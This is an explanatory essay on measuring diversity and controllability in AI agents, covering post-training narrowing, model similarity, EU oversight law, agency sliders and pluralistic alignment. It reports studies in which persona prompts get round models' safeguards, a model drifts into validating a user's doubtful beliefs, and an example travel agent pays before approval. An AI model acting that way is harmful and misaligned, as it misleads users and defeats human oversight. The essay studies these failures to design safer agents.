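Take two axes for the travel agent: whether it asks before paying and whether it states its assumptions. Score each as 0 for no and 1 for yes, so that a run at (0,0) does neither and a run at (1,1) does both. Each run $i$ then has a descriptor vector $z_i = b(\tau_i)$. The mean pairwise distance over $G$ runs is

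$$D_{\text{pair}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$$

Fu and colleagues use this measure and also one based on a similarity matrix $K$. Each entry of $K$ compares two runs, with a value of 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart:

$$K_{ij} = e^{-\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2/\sigma}, \qquad D_{\det} = \log\det(K + \eta I)$$

The determinant is close to zero when runs duplicate one another and grows as they spread out in different directions. The small number $\eta$ keeps the logarithm finite, and $\sigma$ sets how far apart two runs must be to count as different.

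Other measures work with cells instead of distances. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one run. Entropy also takes account of how evenly the runs fall across the cells. If $p_c$ is the share of runs in cell $c$,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

and $2^H$ is the effective number of behaviours, meaning the number of equally common behaviours that would give the same entropy.

The table shows these measures for three invented sets of four runs, with $\sigma = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$.

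| Four runs | Mean distance | Log-determinant | Cells covered | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (0,0), (0,0), (1,1) | 0.71 | −8.1 | 2 of 4 | 1.75 |
| (0,0), (0,0), (1,1), (1,1) | 0.94 | −7.8 | 2 of 4 | 2 |
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 1.14 | −0.5 | 4 of 4 | 4 |

The mean distance rises by a third between the top and middle rows, although the agent only repeats the same two behaviours more evenly. A designer who looked at distance alone could mistake this for a larger range of behaviour. The log-determinant barely changes between those rows, then jumps when the duplicates disappear. Coverage shows most directly that no new behaviour appeared, but it ignores frequency, so a single accidental run can fill a cell.

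None of these formulas accounts for whether the runs succeeded, so an agent that fails in many different ways could score well on all of them. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by grouping successful runs that follow essentially the same strategy and dividing the number of groups by the total number of runs. If four of an agent's ten runs succeed and use three strategies between them, the agent scores 0.3. The paper also reports a version that replaces the number of groups with the effective number $2^H$.

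A pooled score for several agents can hide where the variety comes from. Suppose two agents make two runs each, producing the four runs in the middle row of the table. Each agent may have made one run at (0,0) and one at (1,1), or one agent may have made both runs at (0,0) and the other both at (1,1). The pooled mean distance is 0.94 either way, but the agents differ only in the second case. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore use a method from ecology and report the variety within each model, the variety between the models' averages, and the variety of the whole pool.

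Sometimes the aim is to match a particular mix, such as the range of preferences in a human population. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the agent's distribution $p$ is from a target distribution $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log_2 \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Dierking and colleagues use it to compare the perspectives in a model's answers with a mix the developer chose. Suppose a survey found that three quarters of travellers want an agent at (0,0) and one quarter want one at (1,1). The top row of the table matches this mix exactly, so its divergence is 0, while the middle row has a divergence of 0.21. The bottom row is the most diverse on every other measure, but its divergence is infinite because half of its runs show behaviours that no traveller wanted.

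Even a perfect match doesn't guarantee each traveller the behaviour they want. An agent that chose between the two behaviours at random, in the right proportions, would suit a randomly chosen traveller only 62.5 per cent of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$). To suit everyone, it would need to be capable of both behaviours and know which one each traveller prefers.

### Why post-training narrows behaviour

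Pretraining text comes from many people, so the model picks up much of their variety. The later training stages, together called post-training, shift probability towards responses that someone has selected or rated highly. This makes good behaviour more reliable, but it can also make acceptable alternatives less likely.

The narrowing can begin with supervised fine-tuning, which usually gives the model one example response per prompt. The training loss is lowest when the model assigns that response a probability of 1, so equally good responses missing from the examples lose probability.

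Training on preferences can then exaggerate small differences in opinion. Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer a travel agent that books at once and 45 per cent prefer one that asks. A standard reward model turns this into a reward gap $\Delta$ equal to the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(55/45) \approx 0.20$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to increase this reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The ideal solution for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

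$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\kappa r(x,y)}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\kappa$ sets how strongly training pursues it. DPO aims at the same solution, and $\kappa$ is the inverse of the $\beta$ in its formula. For two responses $a$ and $b$ with a reward gap of $\Delta$, this gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)}\, e^{\kappa\Delta}$$

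If the starting model was evenly split, $\kappa = 1$ produces the same 55–45 split as the raters. The model books at once 88 per cent of the time with $\kappa = 10$ and 98 per cent with $\kappa = 20$. At $\kappa = 20$, it almost never makes the choice that 45 per cent of the raters preferred.

When two behaviours earn exactly the same reward, the formula leaves their odds unchanged. Training can still narrow the range of behaviour because it works from a limited number of sampled runs. When a route often succeeds, it becomes more likely, so it appears more often in the next batch and is reinforced again, while a route that is never sampled gets no reinforcement. Fu and colleagues give this as a reason trained agents may settle on a few reliable routes. Ko and colleagues point out that in DPO, comparing successful runs with failed ones provides no target for dividing probability among several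 successful routes.

Dierking and colleagues tested whether this pressure affects only a model's default or also what it can do on request. They used everyday questions with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side and tested them throughout training. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to, and at recognising which answer belonged to it. The team found the same pattern with DPO and RLHF, but tested each method on one model.

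A small amount of training on recognising which answer matched which side restored the lost ability. Llama's success at following either instruction rose from near zero to over 90 per cent on new questions, and its default stayed mostly the same. The recognition questions were worded much like the instructions, so some of the recovery may come from that similarity. The post-training that removed the ability was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial models are trained on many goals at once. The experiment shows that post-training can shrink a model's repertoire, but not how much this has happened in the models people use.

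### How similar models' answers are

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence of narrowing. They tested models on summarisation and instruction following after each stage of training, and measured variety in wording, topic and logical content. Models trained with RLHF produced substantially less varied outputs than supervised fine-tuned models, but performed better on inputs unlike their training data.

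*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) reports a much larger test. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and chose 100 for the main experiment. Each of 25 models answered each of the 100 requests 50 times, with settings that allowed a good deal of randomness. An embedding model turned each answer into a vector, and the researchers measured the cosine similarity between vectors, which is close to 1 for texts with similar content.

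Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with pairwise averages between 0.71 and 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. Two versions of Qwen wrote identical mottos for a social media page. Using several models may therefore add less variety than a designer expects.

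The interpretation of these numbers depends on the baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues note that this is a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues searched the original data for answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Even these had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs were above 0.8, depending on how the team identified the ideas. In the original study, 61.2 per cent of pairs were above 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. The models therefore do repeat themselves, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

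The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers appeared to form two groups, around "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues obtained answers from 43 of the original study's models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2 per cent of the answers and weaving in 3.3 per cent, while the rest used many other images. The description of two groups was therefore wrong, and it understated how concentrated the answers were on one idea.

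People are fond of the river metaphor too, and neither study measured how varied human answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. Without a human baseline, nobody can tell from these data whether models' answers are less varied than people's.

Newer models still repeat themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors on 12 topics and found an average similarity within each model of 0.805. Rewording the request could change the scores a great deal. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective rank of the pooled answers, roughly the number of directions in which their embeddings spread, from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could easily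 be due to chance. A large gain in embedding scores therefore need not mean a large gain in ideas, although the count of ideas is uncertain because many of the poetic answers were hard to classify.

### Narrowing in what agents do

Agents that give similar answers may still act differently, and experiments from 2026 have begun to measure their actions directly. Ko and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for three simulated settings: following instructions in a grid world, solving puzzles by changing the rules of a game, and shopping online. They trained it to imitate successful runs and then applied DPO. The table gives averages over the three settings. Coverage is the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of runs.

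| Model | Success rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the tasks | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| After imitation | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| After DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| After DPO, at a higher temperature | 0.67 | 0.39 |

Imitation nearly tripled coverage, since a model that rarely succeeds has few successful strategies to count. DPO then made the agent slightly more successful but less varied, and coverage fell in all three settings. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 brought coverage above its level before DPO. The success rate fell by only one percentage point between those two temperatures, although Ko and colleagues regard the change as trading success for variety. DPO had evidently made the alternative strategies less common without eliminating them.

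Fu and colleagues looked more closely at individual runs of an ALFWorld agent, a model with 7 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning. When the agent had to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, it succeeded in all eight attempts and took the same route in seven of them, although a shorter route existed. When it had to clean a ladle and put it on the dining table, it made the same six moves every time. The tests used a low temperature of 0.4, which would encourage repetition. The study also gives no figures for the agent before reinforcement learning, so it does not show that this training caused the repetition.

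These counts of strategies and routes come from repeats of one instruction, so they measure run-to-run variation. Fu and colleagues also tested part of the agent's repertoire, using tasks with two known solutions. They told the agent which places to avoid, ruling out each solution in turn. The agent succeeded 99 per cent of the time without this restriction and 77 per cent of the time with it. An agent that ignored the restriction would have complied at best about half of the time, so this agent could change its route on request, though not reliably.

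Neither study shows whether agents built on different models are becoming alike. Song and colleagues found distinct habits across current models, which suggests that some population diversity remains and that models using the same metaphor can still differ in how often they search or ask questions.

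## Why responsible design asks for controllable agents

Since current models have distinct habits, a company that deploys an agent also deploys its habits, whether or not anybody chose them. An agent that rarely asks before it pays will go on doing so with other people's money. The usual case for controllability starts here and runs as follows:

1. Agents take actions that have real consequences.
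2. Some person or organisation answers for those consequences.
3. Answering for behaviour requires the ability to set it, predict it and correct it.
4. A responsibly designed agent must therefore be controllable.

The premises support the conclusion, but each of them needs qualifying, and the qualifications change what a designer has to provide.

### How far the argument reaches

The harm an agent can do depends on its tools. A travel agent that can only search may waste its user's afternoon, while one with a payment tool can spend €600 on a trip for the wrong weekend or exceed the authority its user gave it.

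Some actions also cannot be undone. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, notes that no control on the user's machine can reverse a sent message or a published file. Buying a non-refundable fare is similar. The need for control therefore varies from axis to axis. The wording of the agent's closing message, for example, does not need a precise setting.

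Requiring somebody to answer for the consequences of an agent's actions is partly a demand about how people should organise things. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls for humans to keep the final decision rights so that responsibility never passes to machines alone. In practice, several parties share that responsibility. Suppose the agent buys a fare that excludes the traveller's suitcase. The developer trained a model that fills gaps silently, the travel company wrote a prompt that didn't mention luggage, and the traveller never mentioned a suitcase. Making the agent controllable would not settle which of them should pay. An international vocabulary of trustworthiness (ISO/IEC, 2022) lists accountability and controllability as different characteristics, and a product can have one without the other.

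The easiest premise to doubt is that answering for an agent's behaviour requires controlling it. People often answer for things they cannot control, as when a dog's owner pays for a bite that nobody could have foreseen. A travel company could likewise refund every bad booking without changing the agent. Refunds would compensate the travellers but would not prevent more bad bookings, and the company would still need to predict roughly how many refunds to expect. Researchers use the term "meaningful human control" for the stronger demand that people keep enough control to be responsible for more than paying compensation. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) aims to turn that idea into properties that developers can act on.

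Predicting an agent's behaviour can also provide some of the benefits of control without the ability to set that behaviour. If an agent always asks before paying and this can't be changed, the company can choose a different agent for customers who dislike being asked. But switching agents changes every other habit too, so it is a crude form of control.

Containment, such as a spending cap at the bank, is another partial substitute. But a cap only blocks harms that someone could write as a hard rule in advance. It wouldn't block the fare that excludes the suitcase, which is well under the limit.

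The company could instead have a person check every action. Suppose its travel desk handles 500 trips a day with two bookings each, and each check takes 30 seconds. The checks would take one employee more than eight hours a day, and that person would probably stop reading the bookings carefully long before the end. If the agent asked only about payments above €150, and half of the payments exceeded that sum, the checks would take about four hours. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) makes a related point about what people want from automation, which is that users should not have to monitor an AI system in detail or intervene repeatedly. Human checking becomes practical when the company can set how often the agent asks.

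The argument supports a narrower conclusion than the original one. For each axis of behaviour on which an agent could do serious harm, some accountable party needs to be able to set or choose the behaviour, know roughly what it will be in use, and change it when it goes wrong. The argument does not require every axis to be adjustable, or everyone to be able to make adjustments.

### What standards, law and companies ask for

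The technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), guides designers on this subject. It takes its definition from an earlier ISO/IEC vocabulary of AI terms (2022), in which controllability is the property that lets a controller intervene in how an AI system functions. The controller may be an authorised person or another external agent. To be controllable, a system must be able to show the controller its state and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

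For the travel agent, the states might be searching, waiting for approval and paying. A live log and a stop button could then meet both conditions, even if no instruction changed how often the agent asks. This notion of control is weaker than a match between requested and obtained behaviour, but it covers a danger that measuring the match misses. The specification calls this danger an out-of-control state, an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions. A harness that accepted no messages until the end of a run could leave the travel agent in this state halfway through a bad purchase.

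The second condition suits conventional machines better than language models. A harness stops the loop whenever someone presses the stop button, but a model follows an instruction like "ask before paying" only with some probability. Whether the model counts as able to "execute" that instruction therefore depends on what failure rate people will accept.

"Autonomous" also has a stricter meaning in the vocabulary of AI terms than in most marketing. It applies only to a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. By this definition, a travel agent that works unattended for an hour towards a goal its user set is automated but not autonomous.

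ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, and the European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

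- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

These abilities cover predicting and correcting the system, but not adjusting its tendencies, so an agent with a single fixed way of working could in principle comply. But some ways of working make oversight impossible. In Run B, the agent paid for the flight and the hotel before the traveller saw either, so an overseer who could read only its closing message could have overridden those choices only by cancelling. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* similarly recommends a gate before coding agents take external actions, because monitoring those actions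 comes too late. Stopping safely also takes some design. If the traveller presses stop after the agent has cancelled one hotel but before it has booked the next, the traveller is left without a place to sleep.

These duties do not bind an ordinary travel agent, which is probably not high-risk, although an agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on the classification on 19 May 2026. The duties have not started yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), also a law firm's summary, reports that amendments published in July moved the start date for systems listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's page *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems, and confirms that the Act's rules for AI systems also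 apply to agents. Transparency rules already apply to agents that interact with people, including the travel agent.

It remains unclear how a company should meet the oversight duty with an agent. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* puts this first among the questions the Act's technical standards should answer, and those standards are late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives a stricter reading, concluding that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. On that view, companies should start by listing all of the agent's external actions. The travel agent's list would be short, since it can only book, cancel and send messages.

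Some company guidance uses controllability in a sense closer to getting the behaviour one asked for. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lists controllability among the eight dimensions of its responsible AI framework, and its guide *Turning vague agent personality goals into versioned prompts with Amazon Bedrock* explains it as "predictable, steerable behavior". Under the guide's method, teams agree on what an adjective such as "friendly" should mean in particular situations, write those behaviours into the system prompt and compare the assistant's responses with examples they approved earlier. They also save every version of the prompt, so that when a customer complains months later, the company can look up which instructions the assistant had at the time.

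The AWS guide calls a clear statement of the expected behaviour the foundation for steering a system, but stating the behaviour does not ensure it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a model given an exact formality target and a score after every attempt kept overshooting the target. The AWS guide reports no measurements, and it recommends AWS's own products for steering.

### Agency sliders

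A stop button acts on a whole run at once. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose a finer instrument that regulators could use as well as designers. The two researchers, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, want to measure how much agency a system has separately from how intelligent it is. They divide agency into three dimensions:

- **Preference rigidity:** how consistently the system keeps the same preferences and decision patterns across tasks.
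- **Independent operation:** how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification.
- **Goal persistence:** how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

Each dimension would have a slider with a target between −1 and 1. The system would use two linear probes, which are simple models trained on the agent's activations. A reader probe estimates the current level of the dimension, and a control probe supplies a direction for activation steering. While the agent runs, the system keeps adjusting the steering strength until the reader probe's score reaches the target. A strength of 1 would correspond to a shift of one standard deviation in that score on a set of calibration tasks. For the travel agent, a lower independence setting should make it ask more questions, and a lower persistence setting should make it give up sooner when the evening flights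 are full.

Boddy and Joseph describe four uses for such a scale. Regulators could require tests before release, cap agency for all developers, and set stricter limits in sensitive fields. An agent in critical infrastructure, for example, might have low rigidity and independence but high persistence, so that it works reliably and leaves decisions to people. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency. This fits the earlier doubt about whether answering for behaviour requires control, because a company that only pays for damage still depends on someone being able to predict it.

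The paper contains no experiment, and Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the method needs testing. One weakness is that the thermostat controls the reader's score. If the reader has learned to detect talk about asking permission, the score could reach its target while the agent asks no more often than before. Something like this happened when Kocielnik and colleagues steered models with directions taken from personality descriptions, which changed how the models described themselves but did not change their choices. Boddy and Joseph would train their probes on multi-step scenarios, which is more promising. But even the directions that did change behaviour in that experiment largely failed to work in a different game. A legal ceiling on persistence would need a number that means the same thing across tasks and models, and nobody has shown that one exists.

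Agency may also be hard to separate from competence in practice, so limiting it could make an agent less useful. A travel agent with very low persistence, for example, would stop after one failed search and complete fewer trips. That may be acceptable in a sensitive field.

### Who should hold the controls

Anything that helps a careful designer make an agent more cautious can also help someone else make it less cautious. Restricting who may change what is a better response to this risk than removing the controls altogether. Without controls, people could still misuse the agent's default behaviour, and its owner could no longer fix it.

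ISO/IEC deliberately leaves open who or what controls an agent. For the travel agent, it could be the model's developer, the company that deploys it or the traveller, and their interests can conflict. A company that earns a commission on each booking may want an agent that asks few questions, but the traveller pays if the booking is wrong. The developer knows neither of them, but its decisions affect every product that uses the model. Article 14 divides oversight measures between providers and deployers and refers to the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", who need not be the people the system affects.

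A reasonable rule is to let anyone tighten a safeguard but only the person who bears the consequences loosen it. The traveller could then give up the right to approve a payment, while the company could require more approvals but not remove them on the traveller's behalf. Travellers also want different things, which is another reason to leave them some of the choice.

A control that works only most of the time can mislead the people who rely on it. In the invented measurements for the travel agent, requesting an approval rate of 1 produced a rate of 0.9. With two independent bookings per trip, about 19 per cent of trips would include a payment that nobody approved ($1 - 0.9^2$). A traveller who chose "always ask" would feel protected, and the company could answer a complaint by pointing out that the traveller had control. A company offering this setting should therefore either enforce it in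 the harness or tell people how often it fails.

### Whether a stable character is safer

Another objection is that if a few sentences can turn a model into almost any character, some of those characters will be bad. A model with a single dependable character might be safer, even if it is less flexible.

Post-training gives a chat model a default character, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined how firmly this character holds in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a trickster and a ghost, and asked 240 questions under each of five prompts per role, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They then averaged the activations from the responses in which the model took on the role, to represent each role as a point in the model's activation space.

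Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points differ most, gave much the same main direction in all three models. Evaluators and consultants were at one end and bards and ghosts at the other, with the default assistant close to the evaluators and consultants. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average activation over the fully played roles.

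Steering along this axis changed how readily the models took on other identities. When the prompt cast Qwen as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. The models' willingness to play a character also weakened their safeguards. When asked harmful questions directly, they gave harmful answers 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of the time. When the prompt first assigned them a character likely to comply, the rate rose to between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent. Steering towards the assistant end significantly reduced that rate.

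The character can also slip when nobody is trying to change it. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis. In one simulated conversation, the user's relatives were worried, but Qwen ended up assuring the user that they were not losing touch with reality.

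Distance from the assistant end is only a rough warning sign. Its correlation with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

To hold the character in place, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. With $v$ as the direction of the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ as a minimum position on it, the method changes the activation $h$ like this:

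$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the current position on the axis. If $\tau$ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, and the formula adds $2v$, which raises the position to 5. The team set $\tau$ at about the default assistant's usual position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

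This cut harmful responses to the persona prompts by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The team chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so the figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works. None of the tests measured how well a capped model could write a villain for a novelist, a task that capping would probably make harder. The three models were not frontier models, language models played all the users in the drift experiment, and no conversation involved tools. Coding help, the subject closest to agent work, produced little drift. The study therefore does not directly show whether a travel agent's approval rate would slip over a long run.

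The results support the worry about adjustable characters. The models' responses depended strongly on the latest message, which makes a model easy to steer but also easy to push out of character. But activation capping is also a form of control, since the developer uses it to restrict one axis while leaving the others free. In one test, capped Qwen still accepted the role of a broker in insider trading but refused the user's requests or suggested legal alternatives. A designer would do better to ask which parts of an agent's behaviour should be stable and which adjustable.

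### Adjustable defaults inside fixed limits

Designers usually compromise by giving an agent default behaviour that people can change and a smaller set of limits that they cannot. For example, a sample AWS prompt for an assistant that guides citizens through public procedures sets hard limits against giving legal advice or assuring people that they are free from legal risk. Within those limits, the assistant may explain published eligibility rules, suggest a sensible order for the paperwork and treat "I want to sue my landlord" as a request for help with procedure. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, in which the two companies describe how their models should behave, apply the same idea to general-purpose models, with a few rules that no customer can switch off and defaults that businesses and users can adjust.

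For the travel agent, the arrangement might look like this:

| Axis | Fixed limit | What the company may change | What the traveller may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before a consequential action | No payment beyond the budget without a yes | Require more approvals | Waive approval within the budget |
| Number of searches | At least one before each booking | Set a maximum, since it pays for them | Choose any number up to the maximum |
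| States its assumptions | Before paying, states any that affect the price or the use of the ticket | Require more detail | Leave out the minor ones |

The traveller from Lisbon waived approval within the budget by telling the agent to go ahead and book, so Run B's two unapproved payments are allowed. An airline with a policy like τ²-Bench's would have used its right to require more approvals, and Run B would then break the rules. Run A violates a fixed limit because the agent never mentioned that the fare covered only hand luggage, although the run looks more careful because the agent asked twice. Run B violates the same limit because the agent disclosed this only after paying.

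The table shows little of the developer's work. The developer has to train a model that responds to these settings. The developer can also add limits that apply to every product, such as never reporting a booking that does not exist.

Some of the fixed limits are also easier to enforce than others. The harness can hold back any payment that exceeds the budget and refuse any booking that no search preceded. It cannot check for unstated assumptions, because ordinary code has no record of what the model took for granted. That limit depends on the model's behaviour, so the company can only find out how well it holds by testing the agent over many runs.

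## Why responsible design asks for diverse behaviour

Designers have four reasons to want diverse behaviour from agents. The first is that people want different things. Travellers, for example, can choose how often an agent consults them only if the agent has more than one good way of working. The second is that agents which behave alike fail together, the third is that tests need simulated people who differ from each other, and the fourth is that an agent with several strategies can switch when one stops working. These reasons call for different kinds of diversity, so a design that satisfies one may do nothing for the rest.

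### Users who want different things

Travellers differ in whether they want an agent to consult them, so no fixed agent suits them all. Ordinary preference training hides this disagreement because it fits the model to an average rater. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this treats human variation as noise when it is information, and they define three ways a model could reflect it.

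Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public accepts at a given time. Here the window $W(x)$ is the set of all reasonable answers to a query $x$. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole set, so a travel agent would describe the case for a hotel near the venue, a cheaper one further out and one by the station. This suits advice, but an agent that has to book a hotel must choose one. Someone also has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a badly chosen set gives weak views equal standing with strong ones.

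A steerably pluralistic model takes a query and an attribute $a$, such as a value or a perspective, and gives a response that faithfully reflects $a$. For the travel agent, $a$ might be "asks before paying". Sorensen and colleagues point out that somebody must choose which attributes to allow, and that broad attributes can lead to stereotyping. For example, "Plan this for an elderly traveller" gives the agent little information about what a particular 75-year-old wants.

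Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each response as often as a chosen population would. This is useful for simulating a survey, though Sorensen and colleagues found that most aligned models were worse at it than their pretrained versions. But even a model that matches the population perfectly will behave wrongly for many individual travellers. Sorensen and colleagues also note that this randomness is unwelcome where behaviour needs tight control, such as in customer support.

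The argument from differing users therefore mainly requires a repertoire, as steerable pluralism describes. Distributional pluralism instead requires variation from run to run. Overton pluralism puts several options into one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this, whereas an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, merged the outputs of models built for different communities.

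A more recent survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), keeps the three forms and adds the question of whose judgements define success: a whole population's, a country's or a subgroup's. The travel company faces this when it sets a default for people who never open the settings. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a family of formulas for combining people's ratings $u_1, \dots, u_n$:

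$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary average, with $\alpha = 1$ it is the geometric mean, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the lowest rating. Suppose three travellers rate "never ask" at 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and "ask above €150" at 6, 6 and 6. "Never ask" has the higher average, 6.3 to 6, but "ask above €150" has the higher geometric mean, 6 to 4.3, and the higher minimum, 6 to 1. An adjustable agent could avoid the choice, but only for travellers who adjust it.

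The obvious worry is that varied behaviour is less predictable. For an agent that varies at random this is correct, but not for one that varies on request. If $b$ is the behaviour and $r$ the request, the entropy of behaviour across all users splits into two parts:

$$H(b) = I(b;r) + H(b \mid r)$$

The first term, the mutual information, measures the variety that the request accounts for, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains once the request is known. Suppose half of all travellers want the agent to ask for approval before payments and half do not. An agent that follows these instructions and an agent that chooses at random both have an entropy of 1 bit. When the agent follows instructions, the whole bit is in the first term and anyone who knows the setting can predict what the agent will do, whereas random choice puts the whole bit in the second term. Even variety that follows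 instructions makes more work for the company's support staff, who must look up a traveller's settings before they can tell whether the agent misbehaved.

### Agents that fail together

Suppose three agents vote on whether a fare includes a suitcase, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two agents err or all three do:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

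The vote cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that the error rate keeps falling towards zero as more agents are added, if the agents are independent and each is right more than half of the time. If the errors are fully correlated, the three agents are always right or wrong together, so the vote is still wrong 10 per cent of the time and costs three times as much as one agent.

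Real models are in between. In a simple approximation, the three agents share a single outcome with probability $\rho$ and err independently otherwise, so $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them. The majority's error rate is then $0.1\rho + 0.028(1-\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.39$ it is 5.6 per cent, so voting gives about 60 per cent of the benefit it would give with independent agents.

The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that $k$ correlated judges are worth is roughly

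$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

which here gives 2.2. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. The panel scored 72.0 per cent and its best member 71.8. On two other datasets the best member beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli deliberately included many items that divide people, so some of the "errors" may be defensible minority readings.

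Models also share errors on questions with clearer answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture, so better models may make the problem worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that failing models chose the same wrong option even more often, 87 per cent of the time. On that test, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per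 cent of questions.

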